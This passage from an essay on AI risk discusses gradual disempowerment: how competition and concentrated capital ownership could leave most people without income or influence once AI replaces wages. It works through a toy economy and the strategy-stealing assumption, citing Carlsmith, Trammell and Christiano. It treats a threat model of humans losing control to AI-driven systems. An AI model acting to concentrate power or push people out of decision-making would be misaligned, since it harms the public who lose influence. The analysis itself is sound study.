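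Another reply is that people would notice and respond. They still have votes, savings and valuable labour, and could use these to secure a lasting share of the capital before their work loses its value. Trustworthy AI advisers could warn them when a policy would reduce their influence. This is a good answer to the claim that nobody would see what was happening, but a weaker answer to the problem of competition, because a country or company that sees the danger may still fall behind if it acts alone. Access to the advice might also be unequal. MacAskill and Davidson discuss a future in which only a small elite has superintelligent financial and strategic advice, and ask how to avoid it.

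*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines two accounts of gradual catastrophe, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, and observes that such accounts assume, openly or not, that technical progress continues without interruption while people lose power. That assumption is doubtful in the worst cases, because advanced AI needs chip factories, power grids and enforceable contracts, which a society with failing institutions might be unable to maintain. It is less doubtful in relative disempowerment, where institutions still function but serve someone else.

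Carlsmith thinks the clearest way to put the worry behind *Gradual Disempowerment* is that some competitive disadvantages would remain even after people solved alignment. If so, owners with obedient AI could keep their share of wealth, but they would also have to keep saving, choose successors who will use the wealth as the owners would want, and remain able to redirect what they own.

### A few owners or all of humanity

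Even if capital owners keep their share of resources, most people might not keep theirs. Suppose 100 people live in an economy that produces 100 units a year, 60 as wages and 40 as returns on capital. The ten richest own 80% of the capital and earn 30% of the wages, so they receive 50 units and the other ninety people share 50. AI then raises output tenfold and wages fall to zero. If ownership doesn't change, the ten receive 800 units and the ninety receive 200.

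The ninety are four times richer than before, but their share of income has fallen from 50% to 20%. Anyone among them who lived entirely on wages now has no income. If the ten save more of their income than the ninety, the gap will keep growing. Humans as a group have lost no income to AI, and the strategy-stealing assumption, which compares groups by their resources, could be true in this economy.

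Saving for later can have the same effect. When Wiblin asked about one group coming to control the world through patient investment, Trammell agreed that this was a risk for everyone who didn't share its values. He said people of all views should think about when to spend, but that is little help to those who can't afford to save.

Concentrated ownership also makes the remaining influence more fragile. Dickens notes that when a few donors hold most of a movement's money, expropriation or a change of heart does far more damage. Likewise, if one person controlled humanity's entire share, successful manipulation or a bad choice of heir could redirect all of it.

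Concentrated ownership would also narrow the range of values that shape the future. Christiano suspected that altruistic preferences could supply most of the future's value with only 1% of the resources. If 1% of people hold such preferences and wealth is spread evenly over billions of people, altruists will have about 1% of the resources. If a hundred people own everything, and they are as likely to be altruists as anyone else, there is a 37% chance that none of them is. People who want to prevent this concentration have the most leverage while companies and governments still need their work.
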